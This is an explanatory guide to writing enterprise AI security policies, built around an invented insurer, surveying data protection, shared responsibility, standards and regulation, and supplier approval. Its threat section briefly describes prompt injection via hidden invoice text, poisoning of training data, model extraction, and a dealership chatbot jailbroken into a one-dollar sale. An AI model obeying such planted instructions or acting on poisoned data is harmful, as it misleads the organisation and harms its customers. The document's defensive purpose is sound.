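# Enterprise AI Security and Safety Policies: Classifying Data, Controlling Access and Protecting Deployed Models

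## What an enterprise AI security policy protects

An enterprise AI security policy sets out which AI systems an organisation may run, what data those systems may receive, who may use them, how to protect the machines and files behind them, and what to check before and after release. It usually extends the organisation's existing information security policy. *An Introduction to Information Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an information security policy as all the directives, rules and practices that govern how an organisation manages, protects and distributes information. AI models make these rules harder to apply because a model combines text from several sources, and its output may contain parts of any of them.

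A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff has three *deployed models*, meaning trained AI models in real use. Staff draft letters and search their files with an office assistant, a finished product the insurer subscribes to. Customers ask questions through a website chatbot that the insurer's own developers built around a supplier's model. In the claims department, a third model reads each claim file and suggests how much the human handler should pay. The insurer made this model by training an openly available one further on its own past claims, which is called *fine-tuning*, and runs it in house.

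### What happens to a request

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer logs in to the chatbot and asks whether her home policy covers a burst pipe. The chatbot application checks who she is, then searches a store of documents for relevant ones, such as the wording of her policy and a note on her last claim. Fetching documents when a request arrives and adding them to the prompt is *retrieval*, often called RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation. The application combines these documents with her question and a *system prompt*, the developers' standing instructions. It sends all of this to a *model endpoint*, the network address where the supplier's model accepts requests, along with a secret key proving that the request comes from the insurer. The model produces a reply, which the application may run through a *guardrail*, a filter that blocks or changes unwanted text, before showing it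 to her. A copy of the exchange goes into a log.

Prompts, attached files, retrieved documents and replies make up the *inference data*, which needs protection at every stop on this route. The log is the easiest stop to forget. If the invented insurer restricts access to its claims database but lets every developer read the chatbot's log, the developers can read the claims that customers asked about.

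*Training data*, the material from which a model learned, needs protection against tampering as much as against disclosure. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, points out that models take their decision logic from data, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the logic. The invented insurer's past claims are therefore sensitive both as records about people and as the data that shaped the claims model's decisions. The model files also need protection because they hold the numbers set in training, which are expensive to produce and may carry traces of the claims. So do credentials such as the chatbot's key to the endpoint. This key is a *non-human identity*, a credential that belongs to a program rather than a person, and anyone who copies it can send requests in the insurer's name and at its expense.

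Much of the difficulty arises because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, traces many weaknesses to this flaw and compares it to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An administrator can give each user of a database different rights to its records, but AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that no such mechanism exists inside a model, either for what it learned in training or for what arrives in the prompt. If retrieval mistakenly pulls in a claim filed by the customer's neighbour, nothing in the model reliably prevents its disclosure. AWS recommends applying *least privilege*, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs, before a document enters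 the prompt.

The model's reply also needs monitoring, because an application can turn it into part of a web page or into a command that runs without human review. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act in other systems, such as by sending mail or changing records, and feeds the results back to the model as input for the next step. If the fictional insurer let its chatbot change a customer's address, a badly worded or hostile request could also damage the customer database.

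### Three ways of running a model

The invented insurer's systems represent the three common forms of deployment. The office assistant is bought as a service, and the supplier runs everything from the hardware to the user interface. The chatbot calls a supplier's model through an endpoint, and the insurer writes the application around it. The claims model runs on machines the insurer controls, so the insurer manages the whole *workload*, meaning the running software that serves the model, along with its machines, containers, files and credentials.

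How the duties fall in each form is the subject of CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Condensed, and with the supplier's side simplified, the division looks like this:

| | Product bought as a service | Supplier's model through an endpoint | Model on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insurer's example | Office assistant | Customer chatbot | Claims model |
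| Data put in, user accounts, rules of use | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| Application: system prompt, retrieval, guardrails | Supplier builds, organisation configures | Organisation, on top of the supplier's basic guardrails | Organisation |
| Serving software and machines | Supplier | Supplier | Organisation (on rented machines, the cloud provider maintains the hardware) |
| The model itself | Supplier | Supplier makes it, organisation evaluates and chooses it | Organisation procures and deploys it and answers for its safety |

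The row for data, accounts and rules is the same in every column. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* likewise explains that the customer of any cloud service is always responsible for its data, identities, staff devices and settings, and that a careless setting can expose data on an otherwise secure platform.

Responsibility for retrieved documents is harder to assign. CoSAI makes the application's developer responsible for them when a bought product retrieves them. That fits the invented insurer's office assistant badly, because the documents it retrieves are the insurer's own mail and files. Each file has an *access control list* (ACL), which records the people and groups that may open it. If the list on a salary spreadsheet admits all 2,000 staff, the assistant can find the spreadsheet for any of them who asks. Microsoft leaves access controls on connected data to the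 customer, and CoSAI itself makes the customer responsible for data governance in bought products, so it is better for a policy to treat the permissions as the organisation's own job.

CoSAI's guiding principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, yet its summary table marks the customer's part as "shared" in about half of its cells. The principle works only if the components are defined narrowly, as CoSAI does for a case in which an attacker's instructions get past a chatbot's guardrails and extract personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping its customers' processes separate. The application's developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from personal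 data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for *data classification* (sorting data into named levels by the harm that its loss, alteration or disclosure would do), for deciding which data the chatbot could reach, and for having a plan when things go wrong. At the invented insurer, the developer and the deploying organisation are the same company, so it has two of the four sets of responsibilities, including the access limits that would have protected the data. A table of this kind settles only who should act, and CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to contracts and the law.

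AWS divides deployments more finely, into five scopes that range from public chat sites to models that an organisation trains from scratch. For a policy writer, its most useful distinction is between consumer and enterprise services, which both count as "bought as a service". Providers of consumer services may use what people type to improve their models, whereas enterprise products tend to come with contractual protections and a way to opt out. The free and paid versions of a chat tool can look identical, so a rule that approves the tool without specifying the version covers both.

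Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, use a supplier's model only where those products fall short, and leave custom models to those with deep expertise. Microsoft sells finished products and so has an interest in this advice, but the table supports the reasoning because each step to the right adds duties. However, the risks CoSAI lists for bought products include limited visibility into how the model behaves and what went into its training, and dependence on the provider's safety systems.

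### Policies, standards, controls and procedures

People use these words loosely, and an auditor will not. In NIST's scheme a policy is a broad statement of what management has decided. A standard makes a particular technology, setting or method compulsory throughout the organisation. A procedure sets out the detailed steps for one task. A control is a specific safeguard that the organisation can put in place and check. One decision at the invented insurer might run through all of them:

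- Policy: staff may put customers' health information only into AI systems that the company has approved for it.
- Standard: every approved system uses the company's single sign-on and deletes prompts after 30 days.
- Control: a filter on the office network blocks uploads of claim files to any other AI site.
- Procedure: to give a new claims handler access, the IT desk checks the manager's request, adds the handler to the right group, and records the date and the approver.

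"Standard" here means an in-house rule, which NIST warns against confusing with national or international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. The same handbook recommends keeping policy clearly separate from the means of carrying it out, since there is usually more than one way to reach a policy's goal. The fictional insurer could therefore replace its network filter with a better one without going back to the board.

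NIST also distinguishes issue-specific policies from system-specific ones. Issue-specific policies tell staff how to use a technology and need regular review as it changes, while system-specific policies tell administrators how to configure a particular system. The hypothetical insurer needs both, with one set of AI rules for all 2,000 staff and another for whoever runs the claims model. Technical enforcement has limits. NIST gives the example of a system that sends confidential reports to only one printer, which achieves nothing if anyone can walk up to that printer. Similarly, a guardrail that strips medical details from the chatbot's replies does little good if the log keeps the unfiltered version.

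### Security and safety

Security concerns attackers and leaks, while safety concerns harmful or wrong behaviour with no attacker involved. CoSAI cites a chatbot case of each kind. In the safety case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer information about bereavement fares that contradicted the airline's policy, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. In the security case, a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar.

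The boundary between security and safety is less clear than the definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures such as plain inaccuracy because no adversary causes them. But general information security has long covered more than attacks, and NIST's handbook lists careless mistakes, power cuts and floods among the threats to a system. A clerk who accidentally sends a file to the wrong place has caused a security incident. A safety failure is different because the model itself behaves badly while people use it as intended.

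Company policies now cover both security and safety, for practical reasons. A customer who gets a false answer has the same complaint whether or not somebody planted it. The controls also overlap. Microsoft describes a single safety system around a model that screens for both hateful content and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. AWS tells organisations that build their own applications to include AI safety in the same threat modelling as data security. The cause of a problem is also often unclear at first. If the invented insurer's claims model starts recommending that the company refuse valid claims from one town, the cause might be a skew in the old claims or sabotage, and the same people will read the same logs to find out. However, security tests can't replace safety tests, or the reverse, because a chatbot that resists every planted instruction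 can still misstate the terms of cover.

### The main threats

Staff can leak data without an attacker being involved. For example, an employee who pastes a customer's medical report into a chat tool to get a summary sends the text to a company that may have no agreement with the employer. Using a tool the organisation never approved is called *shadow AI*. CoSAI attributes its spread to gaps between IT security, business units and vendors, where nobody is responsible for looking for it.

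*Prompt injection* is text planted in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it in directly or hide it in something the system will read later. For example, a dishonest claimant could put "recommend full payment" in white letters on a white invoice that the claims model will read.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker adds to or alters the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. An attacker could teach the invented insurer's claims model to favour one repair firm by slipping records of prompt payment to that firm into the past claims.

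In *model inversion*, an attacker works back from a model's answers to the data it learned from, and might recover details of a real claimant's injuries from the claims model. The nearest entries in Vassilev and colleagues' glossary are "data reconstruction" and "training data extraction", which are the terms to search for.

*Model theft* can mean copying the model's files. An attacker without access to the files can instead send the model many queries and build an imitation from the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. The imitation typically performs about as well as the original but isn't an exact copy. Thieves often want a model because knowing its inner workings helps them devise stronger attacks on the original.

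Stolen credentials can undo most other precautions. An attacker with a staff member's password or a program's key appears to be a legitimate user, and Microsoft notes that one compromised identity can give access to cloud resources even when everything else is secured.

These definitions will soon need checking again, because on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks focused on agents. Comments on the draft are open until 18 December.

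## The recognised standards and their status

NIST's draft list of attacks on agents is one of about a dozen outside documents that a company can build an AI security policy on. These documents serve different purposes, which are easy to confuse. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, for example, but not against a list of attacks. Customers learn very little from a supplier's claim to be "aligned with NIST", because NIST publishes a control catalogue, risk frameworks and an attack taxonomy, all of which are voluntary for most private companies.

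### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

Since autumn 2026 US federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as President Trump ordered on 29 September in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A simple program that predicts machine failures is therefore SI in a federal document, although AI companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to change older regulations, contracts or grants.

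NIST has renamed two relevant projects. Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) on 20 October, and the web page for the Cyber AI Profile is now headed *Cyber SI Profile*. Earlier publications keep their old titles, so searches should cover both names. Usage is still uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

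### Management systems

A management system is the routine by which an organisation sets rules, assigns responsibility for them, checks the results and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. The organisation must decide which AI systems to cover, adopt an AI policy, assess the risks, assess the effects on people outside the organisation, run internal audits and have top management review the findings. ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, sets requirements for managing information security in general. The two standards share a clause structure, so a company already certified to 27001 can add AI to its existing audits and reviews.

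Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, audit companies against both standards and issue the certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. It proves less than buyers tend to assume, because the company chooses the scope and the auditor examines how the company manages its risks without testing the model by attacking it. If the invented insurer certified only its claims department, the certificate would not cover its website chatbot. The company also chooses its safeguards and explains its omissions in a *statement of applicability*, which a buyer should ask for together with the certificate.

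### Control catalogues

ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to implement the 93 controls listed in the annex to ISO/IEC 27001. It is guidance, so organisations are certified against ISO/IEC 27001.

NIST's SP 800-53 is much bigger, with over a thousand controls and *enhancements*, additions that strengthen a basic control. Nobody applies all of them, and a companion volume, SP 800-53B, lists a smaller set, or *baseline*, for each level of system impact (low, moderate or high). "Moderate" means that a breach could do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 entries. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and it applies to private companies mainly through government contracts.

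The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, designed its AI Controls Matrix for AI from the start. Version 1.1 has 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff devices, and comes with separate advice for companies at different points in the supply chain. Control A&A-03 calls for independent audits planned around risk. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released on 22 June, advises model makers to concentrate those audits on the quality of training data, bias and robustness. Control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year, which is a real expense for a small supplier. The matrix binds a company only when a customer writes it into a contract. Suppliers can publish their assessments in the Alliance's STAR for AI registry.

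Europe's nearest equivalent, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is much shorter, with 13 principles in 16 pages. Better known as EN 304 223, it covers design, development, deployment, maintenance and the disposal of data and models, and names the parties mainly responsible for each principle. ETSI, one of the three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises, adopted the text on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicted. ETSI (2026) describes it as a baseline for the whole supply chain, including generative AI. A companion specification, TS 104 216, sets out how assessors should check a system against it.

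ETSI's European Standard EN 304 223 is voluntary, and Estonia's national catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind it. This matters because the AI Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow *harmonised* standards, which the European Commission requests for that purpose and cites in the EU's Official Journal. EN 304 223 instead builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

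### Risk frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers fairness and safety as well as security, but it does not prescribe specific safeguards, and organisations cannot be certified against it. For security, it refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), another voluntary NIST document. Version 2.0 of the CSF lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve.

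*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), sets priorities among the CSF's outcomes for three situations: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The third applies even to a company that runs no AI of its own.

The profile is still a preliminary draft, dated December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish an initial public draft later that year. It held three working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) then summarised feedback from a January meeting, where participants had raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms. In mid-November the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". A policy can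 borrow from the draft but shouldn't cite it as a requirement, since the wording may change twice more before the final version. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes on Mondaq that regulators and plaintiffs could use even a non-binding profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### Threat lists and agency guidance

Threat lists are most useful for finding gaps in a company's controls. The company goes through the attacks one by one and checks which of its safeguards would stop each. The best-known list is the Top 10 for applications built on language models from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy is longer and gives each attack a number, which the overlays use.

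The newest standard is ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO (2026) published on 14 October. According to ISO27001security's independent commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each describing the attack, its consequences, and how to detect and limit it. The commentary also criticises the standard for largely ignoring bugs, accidents and insiders, so the invented insurer would find plenty of guidance on a claimant who hides instructions in an invoice but little on a clerk who pastes a medical report into the wrong chat tool. ISO/IEC 27090 gives information and advice, and a company can't earn a certificate for it.

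Guidance from security agencies, such as the NSA-led joint document on AI data security, is not legally binding on private companies. But it often develops into formal standards, as happened with EN 304 223.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only item here that is itself law. It applies to *high-risk* systems, chiefly those used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III (such as hiring and credit scoring) and those in regulated products under Annex I. Providers must give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout each system's life. The systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, and where appropriate providers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Fines for breaches can reach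 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The legislators left the technical detail of the AI Act to standards, which are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, gives that delay as a reason for postponing the Act's rules. Article 15 of the Act now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

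A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented insurer operated in the EU, a model that set health premiums would be high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A model that suggests payments on home claims seems to fall outside it. If the insurer had launched the premium model in 2026, Article 15 would not apply to it until its design changed significantly. The insurer's lawyers would have to decide whether yearly retraining counts as such a change.

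For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. The July regulation lists the subjects for which authorities can designate outside assessors, and the only Annex III uses on that list are biometric. Every organisation that provides or uses AI in the EU, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

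| Reference | Whom it binds | Outside certificate | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes | 2023 edition |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes | 2022 edition |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | Nobody | No | 2022 edition |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; contractors through contracts | No general one; agencies authorise individual systems | Revision 5, release 5.2.0 |
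| NIST AI overlays (IR 8605 series) | Nobody | No | No volume out; outline of January 2026 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | No legal certificate; public registry of assessments | Version 1.1, June 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | No legal certificate; published assessment method | Adopted December 2025 |
| NIST AI RMF | Nobody | No | Version 1.0, 2023 |
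| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Nobody | No | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nobody | No | Published 14 October 2026 |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Nobody | No | 2025 edition; draft on agents open for comment until 18 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Self-assessment for most Annex III uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

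### How an overlay changes one control

An *overlay* adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. Its writers select and adjust controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, and add advice. NIST plans five volumes for AI: an overview of the method (IR 8605) and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, and agents. It first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then promised the first two volumes by the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. At the start of December the project page offered only the concept paper of August 2025 and an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

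In the outline, NIST's staff start from the attacks in the taxonomy and match them to controls in SP 800-53. They mark the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the whole moderate baseline, and then tailor the selection to AI. NIST may revise that assumption after reader feedback.

AC-6, the control for least privilege, is the first example. In the catalogue it covers both users and the programs acting for them. The overlay entry reads as follows:

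- **Baseline:** yes, AC-6 is in the moderate baseline, so NIST expects the organisation to apply it to its other systems already.
- **Life-cycle phase:** "Continuous". Other controls apply only during training, deployment or maintenance.
- **Assumption:** access to the AI system may run through the organisation's existing identity and access management.
- **Added discussion:** the organisation should work out the minimum access for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model). It should consider giving training pipelines, the services that run the model and the agents that monitor it an unshared identity each. Service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources.
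- **Linked attacks:** AML.011 and AML.013, the taxonomy's numbers for model poisoning and data poisoning.

Three separate programs train, run and monitor the invented insurer's claims model. They use four kinds of material: past claims, model files, incoming claims and logs. If the programs share an account that can read and write everything, each has eight rights, or 24 in all. With separate accounts, they need only six. The training program reads past claims and writes model files, the running program reads model files and incoming claims and writes logs, and the monitoring program reads logs. Someone who took over the running program, which handles documents from strangers, could no longer alter the past claims or the model, which is why the entry refers to poisoning.

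The attack links are incomplete, however. Least privilege (AC-6) also limits what an intruder can read, but its entry lists no attacks on confidentiality. NIST links those attacks to another control, SC-07(10), which covers preventing data removal. A company that chose its controls by looking up "data extraction" would miss AC-6, so it should treat the links as a starting point.

The overlay also leaves AC-6's requirement unchanged. All the new material is in the discussion, which in SP 800-53 is explanation, and in much of it NIST asks organisations only to "consider" a step. If the insurer wants a rule an auditor can test, it has to write one itself, such as "Every program that trains, runs or monitors the claims model has its own account." For RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, NIST does fill in a blank in the control, so that scans take place at deployment, after significant changes to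 the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets.

The outline covers eleven controls and enhancements this way. Five are in the moderate baseline and six would be additions. None has new requirement wording, and only RA-5 has a new value. Another 48 candidates, from penetration testing to automatic voltage controls, are still undecided. The volume covers predictive AI, with equipment maintenance and the screening of job applicants as its two cases. It fits the claims model, which predicts a payment, but the model also reads free text, so the insurer may need the generative volume too. NIST says organisations can combine the volumes.

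### A small firm, a bank and a federal contractor

An architecture practice with 20 staff and one AI assistant bought from a supplier has no moderate baseline to adapt, and the effort of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be better put into passwords and permissions. EN 304 223 is more suitable, mainly as a source of questions for the supplier, and is free to download. The practice can also ask for the supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and check that its scope includes the AI product. Getting its own certificate makes sense once a client insists on one.

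A bank has the opposite problem, with too many frameworks already. An EU bank must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has set binding rules on technology risk for financial firms, including insurers, since January 2025. If it uses AI to score the creditworthiness of individuals, Article 15 of the AI Act will also apply. A new document is useful to such a bank if it lets the AI team report in terms that risk managers already use. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* presents the Cyber AI Profile as such a common language. ISO/IEC 42001 can help organise the evidence for a regulator, but the certificate doesn't show compliance with the AI Act. The invented insurer's situation is closer to the bank's than to the architects'.

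A US federal contractor's contract determines which standards apply. A company that runs a system on an agency's behalf usually falls under an SP 800-53 baseline, while one that keeps sensitive government information on its own machines is more likely to fall under SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements drawn from the same catalogue. Military contractors may also need a certificate under the CMMC programme. NIST invites organisations to use as much or as little of the overlays as suits them. A contractor can use the January outline to prepare, but it should not promise compliance with IR 8605 while no volume exists. New contracts may use the term "SI", which covers the same systems as before until Congress or an agency changes the definition.

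### Extend existing controls or adopt a separate AI standard

NIST gives practical reasons for extending what a company already has. *COSAiS Use Cases* observes that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on, and that many organisations already have SP 800-53 controls and people who know how to assess them. The claims model runs on servers with accounts, patches and logs like any other, so one access review can cover both it and the payroll system. A separate AI programme may produce a second list of accounts that doesn't match the first. Megas and colleagues likewise don't intend their profile to replace existing frameworks.

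The argument for a separate standard is that existing security controls don't cover everything AI needs. ETSI points to data poisoning and prompt injection, which ordinary software does not face in the same form. NIST's outline partly supports this argument, because more than half of its worked examples lie outside the moderate baseline and because NIST asks reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks. A company can also apply every control in the baseline without asking whether it should let a model suggest payments, who the model's mistakes might harm, or how a customer can contest the result. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to answer questions like these, which fall outside security.

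NIST's overlays refine existing security controls, so a company without a working security programme would have nothing to apply them to. A company that has one, like the invented insurer, would do better to keep one set of security controls and add AI-specific rules to it, starting with separate accounts for the claims model's programs. Someone outside the security team needs to be responsible for questions about harm to customers, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a reasonable framework for that work even if the insurer never pays for the audit.

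## Listing the AI in use and approving suppliers

A company can't apply any of these standards to an AI system it doesn't know it has, so it needs an inventory first. NIST asks for one in the "govern" part of its AI RMF and lets each organisation decide how much effort to put into it. The inventory is usually a register, a table with one entry per system. AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* suggests that a company may be able to build it on its existing list of IT equipment and software.

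### The register

The Australian Government's *AI register template* (2026) is a free starting point, with fields including the owner, version, purpose, data sources and known limitations. Some of its descriptions are beside the wrong field, so the field names and examples are a better guide. It has no field for the systems an AI tool connects to or the date of the next review. A security team needs both, because the connections show how far an intruder could get through the tool, and entries without a review date tend to become outdated.

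With those fields added, the entry for the invented insurer's chatbot might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Customer chatbot, release 3, on a dated version of the supplier's model |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions about their cover; may not decide claims |
| Deployment form | Supplier's model through an endpoint, application written in house |
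| Data classes | Customers' policy and claim records; public policy wordings; whatever customers type, which may include health details |
| Connected systems | Customer login, document store (read only), chat log |
| Users | Logged-in customers; two service managers can read the log |
| Supplier | Business contract; no training on inputs; supplier deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the model, the terms or the connections change |

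The owner should be a person with the authority to switch the system off, because nobody can hold an entire IT department to a review date. One product may need several entries. If the insurer's personnel department started using the office assistant to rank job applicants, that use would need its own entry, because the AI Act classifies hiring, but not drafting letters, as a high-risk purpose.

The Australian Government wants staff to log each new system once the organisation has approved it. A register filled only this way omits tools that people use without asking permission.

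### Finding unregistered AI

*Network logs* show which outside addresses the office's computers contact, so they reveal heavy use of well-known chat sites. They don't cover phones on mobile data or home laptops that bypass the company's network. They also usually don't show whether someone used a company account or a personal one at the same address.

*Single sign-on records* list the services that staff use through their company login, and often what each service may do, such as read the user's mail. They don't include accounts opened with a private email address.

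*Expense claims* show paid subscriptions, even a single claims handler's $20-a-month plan, but not free tools. *Browser management tools* can list the extensions on company machines, and some detect when staff paste text into a chat site. These tools cover only browsers the company manages.

A *staff survey* can reveal AI use on private phones and why people went around the approved tools. It works badly if people expect punishment, so the fictional insurer might make it anonymous and promise not to discipline anyone for tools declared within a month.

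The insurer can use two incomplete lists to estimate roughly how many AI tools both missed. Suppose its network logs show 30 tools and its survey shows 20, with 12 on both lists. The survey found 12 of the 30 tools in the logs, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the tools in use, the total is about 50. The two lists contain 38 different tools (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that tools in the logs are no more likely than others to appear in the survey. Popular tools are probably more likely to appear in both, in which case the true total is higher.

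All five methods can miss AI features inside software the company already owns. When a supplier adds a "summarise" button to a mail program, the network address, login and invoice stay the same, and no new extension appears. Staff who use the button may not think to mention it in a survey. Google (2026), for example, turns on its Gemini app by default for organisations that subscribe to its Workspace office software, and administrators who don't want it have to switch it off. A supplier's certificates may not cover a new feature either. Google's ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates for Gemini don't extend to Gemini in Chrome. The company therefore needs someone to read suppliers' release notes and check the administrator settings, perhaps every quarter. New contracts can also require notice before a supplier switches on AI.

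### Banning public tools or offering approved ones

After such a search, the hypothetical insurer will have a list of unapproved tools, and it can either block them or offer staff alternatives.

The argument for a ban is that nobody can take back what they have pasted, and the suppliers' own warnings support it. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers personal accounts, Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. A court order in a lawsuit by the New York Times also made OpenAI keep chats it would otherwise have erased. The lawyer Jakubowski (2026), in *AI Security And Access Controls*, describes an American ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, that a defendant's chats with a public AI tool were not privileged. The judge relied partly on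 the tool's terms, which allowed review of the chats and disclosure to third parties. The ruling doesn't settle every case, because the defendant had not been acting on a lawyer's instructions, but an insurer's staff who discuss a disputed claim with a free chatbot run a similar risk.

The argument against a ban is that staff will go on using AI where the company can't see it. The African news site iAfrica cites a survey in which 31% of respondents used generative AI without their employer's knowledge. The same share of the invented insurer's staff would be 620 people. In an earlier survey, 43% of professionals were using ChatGPT or similar tools in January 2023, usually without telling their managers. These figures show that people use AI without asking, but not what happens after a ban. Few employers had any rule about ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its release. iAfrica also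 describes a consultancy whose staff switched to their own phones within weeks of a ban, but that example is hypothetical.

Still, a block on the office network has no effect on a phone. A ban without an approved alternative makes most sense where staff work on locked-down machines and can't bring phones in. For the invented insurer, the stronger arguments on both sides support buying a business version of a tool that staff want, then blocking personal accounts on company machines. The warnings about consumer terms apply less to the business version, and staff have less reason to use their phones instead.

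### The approval decision

That policy works only if approval is quick enough to compete with the free version of a tool. The invented insurer might sort requests into four tiers:

- **Open to all staff.** The company has already reviewed the tool and has a business contract for it. The service desk gives access the same day.
- **Approved for a named team and purpose.** This tier covers anything that handles customer records or connects to another system. The security lead, the data protection officer and the manager who will own the tool decide within ten working days.
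- **Approved by senior management.** Systems that influence decisions about customers, such as the claims model, go to a monthly meeting of executives.
- **Not allowed.** This includes personal accounts used for work and any tool whose supplier may train on what staff enter.

The tiers also keep the queue short. If eight requests arrive each week and one panel can review six, the backlog grows by two a week. After a 13-week quarter, 26 requests are waiting, and a new applicant waits more than four weeks. If five of the eight are for tools in the open tier, the service desk can handle them and the panel has three to review.

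Exceptions need an end date that takes effect automatically. The insurer could allow a team to try an unreviewed tool for 90 days through a sign-on group that expires on the last day. To keep the exception from becoming permanent, the team would need a new reason to renew it, and after one renewal the panel would have to approve or refuse the tool.

Each approval should name the product, the plan and the model, since a supplier's terms can differ between them. For example, some business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the supplier doesn't keep their prompts and replies after processing them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the agreement doesn't cover Claude for Excel or data that outside tools process.

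### Supplier terms

The data a tool may receive depends largely on seven of the supplier's terms: whether the supplier trains on the data, how long it keeps them, whether its staff may read them, where it processes them, which subcontractors receive them, how soon it reports a breach, and how much notice it gives before changing the model.

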